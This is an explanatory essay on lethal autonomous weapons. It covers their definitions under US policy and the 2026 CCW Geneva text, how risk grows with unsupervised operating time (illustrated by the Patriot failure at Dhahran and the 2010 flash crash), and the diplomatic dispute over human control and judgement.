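# Lethal autonomous weapons, long periods without human decisions, and whether the danger lies in their design

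## What an autonomous weapon is and which ones exist

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, can identify, select and attack targets without a person intervening. Diplomats have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, while campaigners call them killer robots. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, the US military has used weapons with autonomous functions for eight decades, and several of the systems that best fit the definition contain nothing most people would now call artificial intelligence. That history matters to the dispute over whether the danger lies in machine intelligence itself or in the choices people make when they design, test and launch these weapons. To judge either view, one needs to know what the machine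 does during an attack and what people have decided beforehand.

### From launch to strike

The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself by striking it. It targets air-defence radars. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, uses it as a worked example in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026).

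Most of the human decisions come before launch. Designers and operators accept that an active hostile radar is a lawful target. They compile a library of the signals such radars emit and set the confidence threshold for a match. A commander orders the mission and sets the area, and the operator launches the weapon. Nobody has to know at launch where any radar is, or whether the area contains one.

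After launch, the munition orbits and its receiver picks up radar emissions (sensing). Software compares each signal with the library (classification). If the match is close enough, that emitter becomes the target (selection), and the munition dives on it (attack). If the radar stops transmitting, the munition aborts. Selecting a target and using force against it are the critical functions. Because flying and sensing are not among them, an autopilot alone does not make a drone an autonomous weapon.

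People can make decisions about an attack when they build the weapon's signal library, set its mission area, and launch it. After launch, they can do so only if the designers have provided a way. The Harop, a related weapon from the Harpy's manufacturer, has a camera and a data link that let an operator choose the target and call off the dive. The Harpy works without either, so its unsupervised period, the time between the last human decision about the attack and the use of force, can last hours.

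Sari's second example, the SPICE-250, leaves more to the machine. It is a guided bomb from the Israeli firm Rafael. In its automatic recognition mode, the bomb's software learns the features of a type of target before the strike, then looks for those features in the picture from the seeker camera. The user sets in advance whether the bomb may attack a secondary target if the main one is missing. A radar pulse is fairly direct evidence of a radar, but visual features are only indirect evidence of a lawful target, because other objects can share them.

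In both weapons, software compares what a sensor detects with stored conditions. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British weapons campaign group Article 36, defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. Every weapon that finds and strikes its own targets needs one, however crude or sophisticated.

### The legal background

Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the laws of war, come up constantly in this debate. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. A target's status can change quickly. *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. Attackers also may not target combatants who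 are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. A Harpy's signal match helps with distinction because it indicates a hostile type of radar, but it doesn't show who is near the antenna, so someone must have assessed proportionality in another way. None of these rules bans a category of weapon merely for being autonomous. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction limits when, where and how armed forces may use existing or near-future autonomous weapons, but cannot support a blanket ban.

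### Remote-controlled, automatic, autonomous

With a remote-controlled weapon, a person watches a video feed, picks the target and fires. The weapon is still remote-controlled if the aircraft flies itself between waypoints, because a person performs the critical functions. An automatic weapon reacts in a fixed way to a simple trigger, as a landmine does to weight. An autonomous weapon interprets sensor data and picks out some objects and not others. There is no sharp technical line between automatic and autonomous weapons. A pressure fuse has a target profile with one condition, an anti-radar munition has a library of radar signals, and an image-recognition system may use features that no engineer specified by hand.

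Decision-support systems are software that proposes targets or attacks to a person, who formally decides. They can shape a bombing campaign, but they are not autonomous weapons.

A second vocabulary describes where the person stands. A human is "in the loop" when a weapon attacks only targets a person has selected, "on the loop" when the weapon selects targets itself while a person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" when it selects and attacks with nobody supervising. The first label misleads people. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), written for the US Congress, equates "human in the loop" with the American category of semi-autonomous weapons, and that category includes fire-and-forget missiles. Once such a missile has left the rail, the pilot may have no way to call it back. The human was in the loop when choosing the target, and is not in it during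 the flight. Nor does "on the loop" guarantee much. A sailor with two seconds to veto a gun's decision and an analyst with ten minutes both qualify. (Whether either has real control of the attack is a separate question.)

### Two definitions

The United States defines autonomous weapons for its own forces in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the older wording, which appears in the United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), an autonomous weapon can, after activation, "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Weapons that an operator supervises and can override also count as autonomous. The revised version omits "human" before "operator", but Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the Directive defines an operator as a person.

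A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The Directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force (text reproduced with comments in Scharre, 2023).

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which drafts text on autonomous weapons for the convention's 128 parties, adopted the newer Geneva wording by consensus on 4 September 2026. Under paragraph 25 of the Group's report, a lethal autonomous weapon system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage (attack) a target "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) analyses this wording.

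People still quote earlier drafts, which were worded differently. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft, referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components, and its opening sentence did not mention loss of life. The Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, held that replacing "functionally integrated" with "operating together" did not change the meaning, but Sari doubts this. Under the earlier wording, a military weather station that feeds data to a missile battery would not be functionally integrated with it, because the battery can fire without that data. "Operating together" is looser. In a network where one drone spots a vehicle, a computer elsewhere classifies it and a launcher somewhere else fires, the components that make up "the weapon" may change from one attack to the next. States could then have to conduct legal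 reviews of equipment that nobody had thought of as a weapon.

Before the Group adopted the paragraph, in den Bosch explained for the record how it should be understood. His statement appears in an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record. His first point was that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, regardless of its primary function or the purpose for which engineers designed it. The words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of attack. The Group had considered proposals based on purpose and primary function and had not adopted them. A munition that its makers meant only for unmanned radar sites therefore fits the characterisation if it can kill.

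His other point concerned the phrase "specific group of targets". Under subparagraph (a), a weapon still counts as autonomous if people merely define a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if they choose the specific target or "specific group of targets" themselves. Bangladesh, in the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), worried that the phrase would let a system choose its own victims within a broad category, and preferred "group of specific targets". The chair answered that the phrase means a grouping the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If the attackers specify only "enemy tanks in this valley" and leave the software to find them, they have defined a class of targets, and the weapon still counts as autonomous.

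The American Army Tactical Missile System is a borderline case. It was designed to carry six submunitions, each of which, according to CNAS, could search for and attack armoured vehicles by itself. If the missile is fired at a tank column that a commander has identified, people have chosen a specific group, so the attack falls outside the Geneva text and counts as semi-autonomous under the American one, even though nobody has decided which tank each submunition will hit. Ireland raised a related objection, that the operator's original assessment of the group becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the farther it travels.

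The two definitions differ most in whether they start from a weapon's intended use or its capability. The American category of semi-autonomous weapons depends on how a crew intends to use the weapon, so the same missile is semi-autonomous when fired at a tank someone has picked and autonomous when sent to circle and find a tank itself. The Geneva text starts from capability, but its exclusion for targets chosen by people means that use matters too. If a crew assigns one specific tank to a missile that could search on its own, the chair's stress on capability is a reason to count the missile as an autonomous weapon, while the exclusion is a reason not to. His statement does not settle the matter, and a chair's oral statement is not binding. At the same meeting, Turkey put on record that it regards the whole characterisation as descriptive.

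### Four weapons under both definitions

| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | GGE characterisation |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure-triggered landmine | Outside; the Directive exempts mines | Unclear; no person intervenes, but a pressure fuse barely "identifies" anything |
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | Inside, if the gun can kill |
| Heat-seeking missile fired at an aircraft the pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | Outside, because a person chose the target |
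| Drone that locks on for its last seconds | Semi-autonomous, if the operator marked the target | Outside on the same condition; doubtful if the software can also find targets itself |

Landmines are hard to classify because they have the feature that troubles critics of autonomous weapons most. They kill whoever meets a condition that someone set long ago. Separate treaties already deal with mines, which is a practical reason to leave them out of the definition but a weak conceptual one. The ICRC evidently sees the similarity, since it wants a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, wording that comes almost unchanged from the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines.

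Close-in guns are designed to shoot down missiles, which carry no people, so a definition based on a weapon's purpose would exclude them. The chair's reading still covers them, because a gun that can hit a missile can also hit a helicopter or a small boat.

A heat-seeking missile steers towards a heat source, so a flare or another aircraft can draw it away from the target the pilot chose. Even if this happens, the missile is still semi-autonomous under the Directive, because the category depends on what the weapon is "intended" to engage.

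The drone is the hardest of the four to classify from the outside. An operator flies it by video and marks a vehicle on the screen, and software keeps that patch of the image centred during the final approach. Used this way, it works like a homing missile with a cheaper seeker. But an overnight software update can enable the same camera and processor to detect vehicles without anyone marking them.

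### What is in use

Defensive systems are the most widespread autonomous weapons. The American Phalanx, a radar-directed gun on many warships, can search for, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself while a crew member stands by to stop it. Armies use similar guns against rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases, and some tanks carry launchers that intercept anti-tank missiles. At least 30 countries had human-supervised defences of this sort by 2015. These defences are automated because an attack that arrives within seconds leaves no time for a person to approve each shot.

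Offensive autonomous weapons are less common, and the examples are old. Israel has exported the Harpy to several countries, including China and India. Artillery shells such as the German SMArt 155 release two submunitions that scan the ground for armoured vehicles and fire at what they detect. Germany has supplied the SMArt 155 to Ukraine.

The war in Ukraine has brought autonomy to much cheaper weapons. Both armies jam the radio links that small attack drones depend on, and a drone flying low tends to lose its signal in the last few hundred metres even without jamming. Manufacturers responded with modules that keep the drone locked on a target after the link fails, though a person still picks the target in most of these attacks. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, drawing on interviews in Ukraine, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share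 of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Nobody has checked those figures in a controlled test.

Some systems reportedly go further. In 2023 the Ukrainian maker of the Saker Scout told journalists that the drone had attacked Russian vehicles on a small scale without an operator's involvement. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, searches for and selects targets itself. Neither claim is proof, since one comes from a manufacturer promoting its product and the other from Russia's opponent in the war. The trend toward such weapons is less doubtful. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) still described lethal autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread development. By September 2026, an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), stated that countries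 were already developing and using weapons that can select and attack targets on their own.

### Have autonomous weapons attacked people?

The best-known case comes from Libya. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo reported that drones and loitering munitions had pursued forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from Tripoli a year earlier. The panel called one of these weapons, the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a lethal autonomous weapon system, and wrote that such systems had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. News outlets around the world took this as the first time a machine had killed a person without a human decision.

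An autonomous attack in Libya is possible, but the report does not establish that one happened. It describes what the Kargu-2 could do and reports that it was used in the battle. It does not identify anyone a Kargu-2 killed after selecting its own target, and it gives no evidence of which mode the munitions were in when they struck. The manufacturer, STM, said afterwards that the drone attacks only when an operator commands it, though a manufacturer would be expected to say this.

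Later evidence of autonomous targeting is stronger for vehicles than for people. A weapon that selects a truck may well kill its driver, but a weapon whose target profile is a human being goes a step further. In August 2026 the ICRC, which follows this closely, still wrote of anti-personnel autonomous weapons as something that might appear "if developed". That wording may reflect caution more than knowledge that none exist. Wreckage rarely shows whether an operator or the software chose the target, because the same drone can fly in either mode. The mission log would show it, but armies do not publish mission logs.

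## How the risk grows with the time a weapon acts alone

The unsupervised period ranges from seconds for a homing missile to years for a mine, and it can last hours for a Harpy. It starts over when a supervisor looks at the current situation and lets the weapon continue, but not when the supervisor has a screen and isn't watching it.

| Weapon | Usual unsupervised period | What people can do after launch |
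|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | Seconds, sometimes minutes | Usually nothing |
| Loitering munition without a data link | Hours | Nothing |
| Armed uncrewed submarine | Weeks | Send orders when it comes up to communicate |
| Sea mine or landmine | Months or years | Find it and clear it |

The submarine is the least certain entry because several navies are building large uncrewed submarines that can stay at sea for weeks, but none has announced sending one out to choose its own targets. Mines have by far the longest record, and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) classes them as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

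Lawyers disagree about when an attack with such a weapon begins. The ICRC says it begins at activation, even if the strike comes days later, because the law requires human judgement and no person takes part after that point. Similarly, under the 1996 protocol on mines, several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay a mine. On this view, whoever activates the weapon must judge in advance every strike it could make, anywhere in its area and at any time until it shuts down, allowing for any reasonably foreseeable change. For a ten-second missile flight, that means judging one place at one moment, but for a month at sea it is closer to forecasting conditions throughout the month.

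### What goes out of date

Suppose a commander sends a loitering weapon at dawn to attack army supply trucks on a road. Reconnaissance that morning found no civilians there.

By noon the front has moved, and families are fleeing along the same road, some in similar trucks. The commander's information about where civilians are is now wrong. The ICRC uses a nearly identical case, a weapon meant to hit utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, as an example of a high risk of hitting people who are fleeing.

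By mid-afternoon, the enemy unit that needed the trucks' supplies has withdrawn. Destroying the trucks would now achieve little, so civilian harm that was proportionate at dawn may be excessive. Many targets are lawful only briefly. A hotel is a military objective while troops are staying in it, and a bridge may be one because an enemy column is about to cross. Some governments argue that attackers should weigh the military advantage of an attack as a whole, which would make the value of any single truck matter less. The ICRC accepts this for a coordinated assault on, for example, an air-defence network, where each destroyed radar contributes to one result. But the attack must still be a finite event with defined limits, and an open-ended patrol that hits whatever targets it finds would probably not qualify.

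The longer a weapon acts alone, the more its conditions of use can come to differ from those in which it was tested, which engineers call a distribution shift. After a day, its estimate of its own position may have drifted, dusk may have altered what its camera picks up, and the enemy has had time to find out what fools it. If the software keeps learning after launch, the weapon's behaviour can also change in ways its user did not foresee.

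In the evening the commander hears about the families and wants to call the weapon back. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. During a missile's flight, such news rarely arrives in time to matter. Over a whole day it is quite likely to arrive, but nobody can act on it if the radio link is lost. The ICRC holds that neither instructions given in advance nor a self-deactivation feature satisfies this duty by itself. The law may have required the commander to use a weapon that could be recalled, if that was feasible.

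For some targets, the risk grows much more slowly. Tanks, warships and military radars are legally military objectives by nature, so their status seldom changes between activation and strike. It is also easier to tell a submarine's sonar signature from a merchant ship's than to tell one truck from another. A week of searching for warships in remote waters may therefore involve less guesswork than an hour of searching for trucks on the road.

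### The arithmetic

Even a low error rate adds up. Suppose a weapon meets r objects an hour that are not lawful targets, and wrongly attacks a fraction f of them. On average it makes rf wrong attacks an hour, or rfT in T hours. If the encounters are independent and the rates stay constant, the chance of no wrong attack is exp(−rfT). The chance of at least one is therefore

1 − exp(−rfT).

If a weapon has 20 encounters an hour and makes an error in one of every thousand, then r = 20 and f = 0.001. The chance of at least one wrong attack is about 2% in an hour, 38% in a day and 76% in three days. The chance passes 50% after about 35 hours. These inputs are illustrative. Armies do not publish such rates for real weapons, and measuring an error rate this low takes a lot of testing.

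To run for 30 days with the same risk as one hour, the weapon would need an error rate 720 times lower, or one mistake in 720,000 encounters. Cutting the number of encounters works just as well. If a weapon in remote waters meets one civilian vessel a week and has the same error rate of one in a thousand, its risk over 30 days is about 0.4%. The weapon over the road exceeds that risk in about a quarter of an hour. Adding weapons raises the risk in the same way as adding hours, so 24 weapons that each fly for one hour carry the same combined risk as one weapon that flies for 24 hours.

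The formula applies to a weapon that can keep attacking. A loitering munition has one warhead, so it can make at most one mistake, and it may use the warhead on a lawful target first. If it finds and attacks a lawful target once every ten hours on average, a rate of 0.1 an hour, the chance of a wrong strike levels off at 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.1), or about 17%, however long it can stay in the air.

Real errors are rarely independent. A classifier that mistakes one ambulance for an armoured vehicle will probably mistake the next one too, and fog affects every encounter until it lifts. Suppose the weapon makes no errors in nine deployments out of ten, and in the tenth an unfamiliar type of civilian truck raises its error rate to one in a hundred. The average error rate is still one in a thousand, but the chance of at least one wrong attack in a day is about 10%, compared with the formula's 38%. When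 errors cluster, the formula overstates the chance that anything goes wrong. It also understates the harm in the bad deployment, where nearly five wrong attacks are expected in a day. A commander may therefore learn very little about the next mission from several without errors.

Assuming a constant error rate can also understate the risk. If sensors degrade or civilians move into the area, the risk per hour rises as the mission goes on, and a short trial would not reveal the increase. If the error rate doubles each day, from one in a thousand on the first day to four in a thousand on the third, the three-day risk is about 97%, compared with 76% at a constant rate.

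### A hundred hours at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot air-defence battery meant to protect the area did not fire at it. The battery's fault grew with running time, and investigators measured the growth. Dhahran is not evidence about machines attacking civilians, because the battery had a crew and failed to fire, unlike the Patriots that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The account below follows *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by what was then the US General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditor for Congress.

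When the Patriot's radar detects something that might be a Scud, the computer predicts where a Scud would be a moment later. It then examines only that part of the sky, known as the range gate. If the object is there, the system treats it as a Scud and tracks it. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection.

The system's timing error grew the longer it ran. Its clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into seconds with 24 binary digits of precision. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the converted time fell short by roughly a ten-millionth of a second per tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error was about a third of a second.

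| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the radar was looking in the wrong place. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

Engineers designed the Patriot to defend against Soviet aircraft in Europe, flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to operate for only a few hours at one site before moving. In Saudi Arabia it was used against missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound, and it stayed in fixed positions where crews could leave it on for days. The arithmetic error had been there from the start, but it became dangerous when people used the system for longer, and against faster targets, than its designers had planned.

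On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli recordings that showed the gate shifting by 20 percent after eight hours. Tracking fails at 50 percent, and the shift grows in proportion to time, so officials could have calculated a limit of about 20 hours. GAO found that they did not do this because they assumed other users were not running their batteries for eight hours or more. They released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long was too long. Switching the battery off and on again would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

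The data came from Israel because American commanders had chosen not to attach recorders to their own batteries, fearing that the devices might shut the system down. The crew at Dhahran could have fixed the fault in a minute and a half, but nobody had told them how many hours the system could safely run. Human presence is not enough to stop a machine from getting worse with time, because somebody also has to know what is decaying and how fast.

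Australia's Robodebt scheme is a civilian example that ran for years. From 2015 to 2019 the government compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with annual tax records, using software that spread each person's yearly income evenly across 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits while unemployed appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those spent out of work. Officials had previously investigated such mismatches before demanding money, but the government largely removed that check and left recipients to disprove the debt. The scheme unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people, and a royal commission condemned it in 2023. The errors came from one rule applied repeatedly, so the scheme harmed more people the longer it ran, without any new fault. Tribunal members began ruling against the method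 in 2017, but the government kept using it for more than two years.

### When machines react to each other

A few seconds can also be too long, if other machines are reacting in the meantime. The standard example comes from the stock market.

On 6 May 2010 an American mutual fund company used a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to a share index. The sale took 20 minutes, though one of that size would normally take about five hours, according to Posner in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*. The program was set to sell a share of recent trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was down nearly 990 points, or 9.1 percent, from the start of the day.

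An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back and prices began to recover, even though the fund's program kept selling for about six more minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Regulators later added a rule that stops trading in an individual stock for five minutes if its price has moved by 10 percent in the previous five, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

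The fund's program followed its instructions. The crash came from how it interacted with other firms' programs, and testing it alone would not have revealed that.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argues that something similar could happen between armies, in what he calls a "flash war". In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that if one side's machines make poor decisions but make them faster, the other side comes under pressure to automate too, even if its generals would rather not. Each side can test its own systems, but not against the enemy's, because it doesn't have them. In a crisis, he argues, the two sets of machines would respond to each other within fractions of a second, and people might discover that they were at war after it had begun. Scharre expects large-scale fighting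 at this speed to be several decades away, if it comes.

Scharre also stresses that people can work with vague orders. Soldiers understand an instruction to defend themselves without starting a war, even if nobody can say precisely what it means. As an example of human judgement, he cites Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose warning system showed five incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov distrusted the new system, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and reported a malfunction. Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, objects that this is a stronger argument against rigid programs than against modern AI, which might take the same context into account. Scharre concedes that it might, but he would not rely on it in a crisis.

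The natural response is to build in circuit breakers. Scharre wrote in an article that CNAS (2018) republished in part that battlefields lack the circuit breakers markets have. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Brown, Gould and Hamilton, two of whom have served in the US Army, propose measuring escalation by factors such as growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. A treaty would require every military AI system to include a breaker tied to this measure. Once escalation passed a set threshold, the breakers would pause or scale back offensive operations on all sides, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening.

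The proposal depends on an authority that can stop everyone at once, as a stock exchange can, so that no one loses ground by stopping. Wars have no such authority, and an army whose weapons pause while the enemy's continue may lose the battle. The three authors acknowledge this, and also that an aggressor might take what it wants while staying below the threshold. They answer that a short-term defeat may be better than a wider war, but a government under attack will not easily accept that. Verification is also a problem, since neither side can readily inspect the other's software in the middle of a crisis. A more modest version needs no treaty. An army can program its own weapons to stop after a certain number of attacks and wait for a person. That would slow its side of an exchange but make it somewhat less effective in combat.

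No war is known to have started this way, so the argument that a flash war could happen rests on analogy and on the incentives Scharre describes. The analogy does support the narrower point that elapsed time alone is a poor measure of the unsupervised period, because the risk depends on how much can happen before a person checks again.

### Limits that people can set before launch

Most proposed remedies restrict a weapon before anyone launches it. The ICRC wants new international rules to limit how long an autonomous weapon operates, over what area, and how many attacks it can make. The rules would also confine these weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature and to places without civilians. Where feasible, a person should be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time. Otherwise, the weapon should destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup feature that switches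 it off if this mechanism fails.

The Group of Governmental Experts used similar language in the Geneva talks in 2023, when it called for limits on target types, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Under the group's more specific draft of December 2025, states should restrict "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements".

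Of these measures, a time limit caps T, keeping the weapon away from civilians reduces r, and restricting it to distinctive targets such as warships should reduce f. A limit on the number of attacks does little to change the chance of a first mistake, but it caps the damage when errors cluster.

Neither the ICRC's proposals nor the December draft gives a figure for hours or square kilometres. Older law on mines did set time limits. Under the 1907 Hague convention on sea mines, an unanchored contact mine had to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it lost control of it. The 1996 protocol allows no more than one in ten remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand to work after 120. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions also uses a numerical limit, exempting certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions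 if, among other conditions, each submunition seeks a single target and can destroy and deactivate itself. A single figure would suit autonomous weapons badly, since an hour over a crowded road can be worse than a month in an empty sea. But without any figure, each army decides for itself what counts as a short mission. Time limits may also not be enough. One year after the 1996 protocol, most governments concluded that such restrictions had not solved the problem of anti-personnel mines, and agreed to ban them.

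Under a separate rule in the December draft, the system must not be able to modify its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. Otherwise, software could extend its own search area or add a type of target after launch, and the commander's assessment would no longer describe the weapon in flight. But a 5 percent increase in the search area might seem insignificant on a map and still take in a village. In the final week of talks, the chair settled on "material" throughout his revised text because he found terms such as "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous, as he explained in a session transcribed by the United Nations. "Material" is probably not much clearer.

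This rule does not shorten the unsupervised period. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, Turkey said for the record on 4 September 2026 that it understands paragraph 36(d) of the Group's report to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person authorised earlier. It added that the references to human control do not require constant direct control in every phase of use. On that reading, a person could set the parameters on Monday and leave the weapon alone until Friday.

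The main military objection to requiring a working communications link at all times is that it would forbid autonomous weapons when communications are lost, which is the situation they are built for. The homing drones in Ukraine are one example, and submarines are another. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, and a submarine that comes up to receive instructions may reveal its position.

This is a strong argument against mandatory remote control, but a weaker one against limits set in advance, because a timer, a boundary or a cap on the number of attacks works without a radio. The ICRC's proposal already provides for cases where supervision is not feasible, and the December draft allowed self-deactivation as an alternative to deactivation by a person.

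Limits set in advance still have military drawbacks. An enemy who knows that a munition shuts down after two hours can switch off their radars for that long. Much of the value of a weapon like the Harpy comes from its endurance, because it keeps radars silent while it is overhead. A weapon can also stay within a boundary only if it can determine its position, and forces that jam radio links usually jam or falsify satellite navigation as well. Designers therefore have to decide before launch whether a weapon that has lost its position should keep searching or shut down.

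## What counts as human control of an attack

People who will not watch an attack can still shape it by setting limits before launch. Governments disagree about whether this counts as human control. The wording they have argued over in Geneva affects how much a person must know about an attack and how late that person must still be able to change it.

### Three standards

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to rule out both a machine that applies force with no human control at all and a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out the requirements for Article 36 in 2016. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user needs accurate information about the weapon, the surroundings and the intended outcome, and enough time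 to judge and intervene. Someone must be accountable afterwards. Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition of campaigners, similarly stressed users' "functional understanding" of a weapon in its *Statement on Box V* (2026). The phrase is still in use, for instance in the ICRC's November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

The United States avoids the word "control". Under Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon itself decides what is appropriate. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, American officials said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment does not require manual control, only human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The Directive also has firmer requirements. For example, a weapon must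 finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise stop or request instructions.

If a commander who knows the area sends a Harpy to hunt radars there for two hours, the launch could satisfy the American standard. The launch is less likely to satisfy Roff and Moyes's list, because nobody can intervene once the weapon is in the air.

The Geneva compromise was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS described as "needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. States were to ensure it through measures such as limits on the mission, a way to deactivate the weapon, and a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations.

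Few governments were enthusiastic about the phrase. In *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, Varella (2025), who follows the talks for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, writes that at an online consultation in May 2025 Austria and Belgium would have preferred "meaningful", while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the term altogether. The American delegation argued that no rule of IHL requires human control as such, and that combining judgement and control into one standard would let each state read it differently. It wanted a list of existing rules and practical measures instead. Britain conceded that IHL contains no separate duty of control, but replied that people cannot comply with the law unless they can make informed judgements and control a weapon's effects.

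Delegations also disagreed about what "judgement" and "control" mean. South Africa used "judgement" for the decision to authorise a weapon's use and "control" for oversight of the weapon as it engages a target. Australia treated design, testing and the setting of parameters as part of control, all of which can be finished before the weapon is launched.

### "Control and human judgement"

In the final week of talks, which began on 31 August 2026, the chair reversed the phrase to "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer modified "control".

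Israel supported the change, saying that the old pairing "strongly invites" readers to assume ongoing human control over the weapon's operation, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. Britain also supported it, arguing that direct human controls are only some of the many controls an army relies on. Pakistan objected that "control" without the adjective suggests that "a machine could control itself". Its delegate argued that people set the area, the duration and the target profile, so the control is as human as the judgement. Norway called even the original order "a major concession", but was willing to accept the reversal if the surrounding paragraphs kept the substance. Human Rights Watch had urged the Group to attach "human" to both nouns in its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

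Pakistan's worry was plausible. Later in the same debate, Finland's delegate pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. The delegate added that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence and "self-control" can still abort it after that point. This feature may well save lives, but it is software responding to conditions that someone anticipated. A government that counts it as control could claim to meet the standard with less human involvement than the old wording implied.

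Delegates argued more about the next sentence, in which the chair had proposed that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the expected effects that the attack will comply with IHL. Norway read this as suggesting that a decision before activation is always enough, although attackers have a duty of constant care and must reassess when circumstances change. Pakistan feared that a determination made in good faith could replace control, since a commander might act carefully and still be unable to restrain the weapon. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act.

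Ireland proposed that people keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore answered that this is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway read the Irish wording to mean that whenever the law requires a judgement, a person must be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment, which would not require continuous supervision. That is still a demanding rule for a Harpy, since news that civilians have arrived would call for a new judgement that nobody could apply to the weapon.

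The adopted report uses the new word order. The chair presented it the following week and described "a requirement" of control and human judgement and a specification of how people exercise them, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. Russia responded that states should choose the forms and methods of control for themselves. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the requirement but criticises the removal of references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those deletions probably matter more than the word order, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do has little basis for judging its effects. Roff and Moyes put predictable, reliable and transparent technology first on their list.

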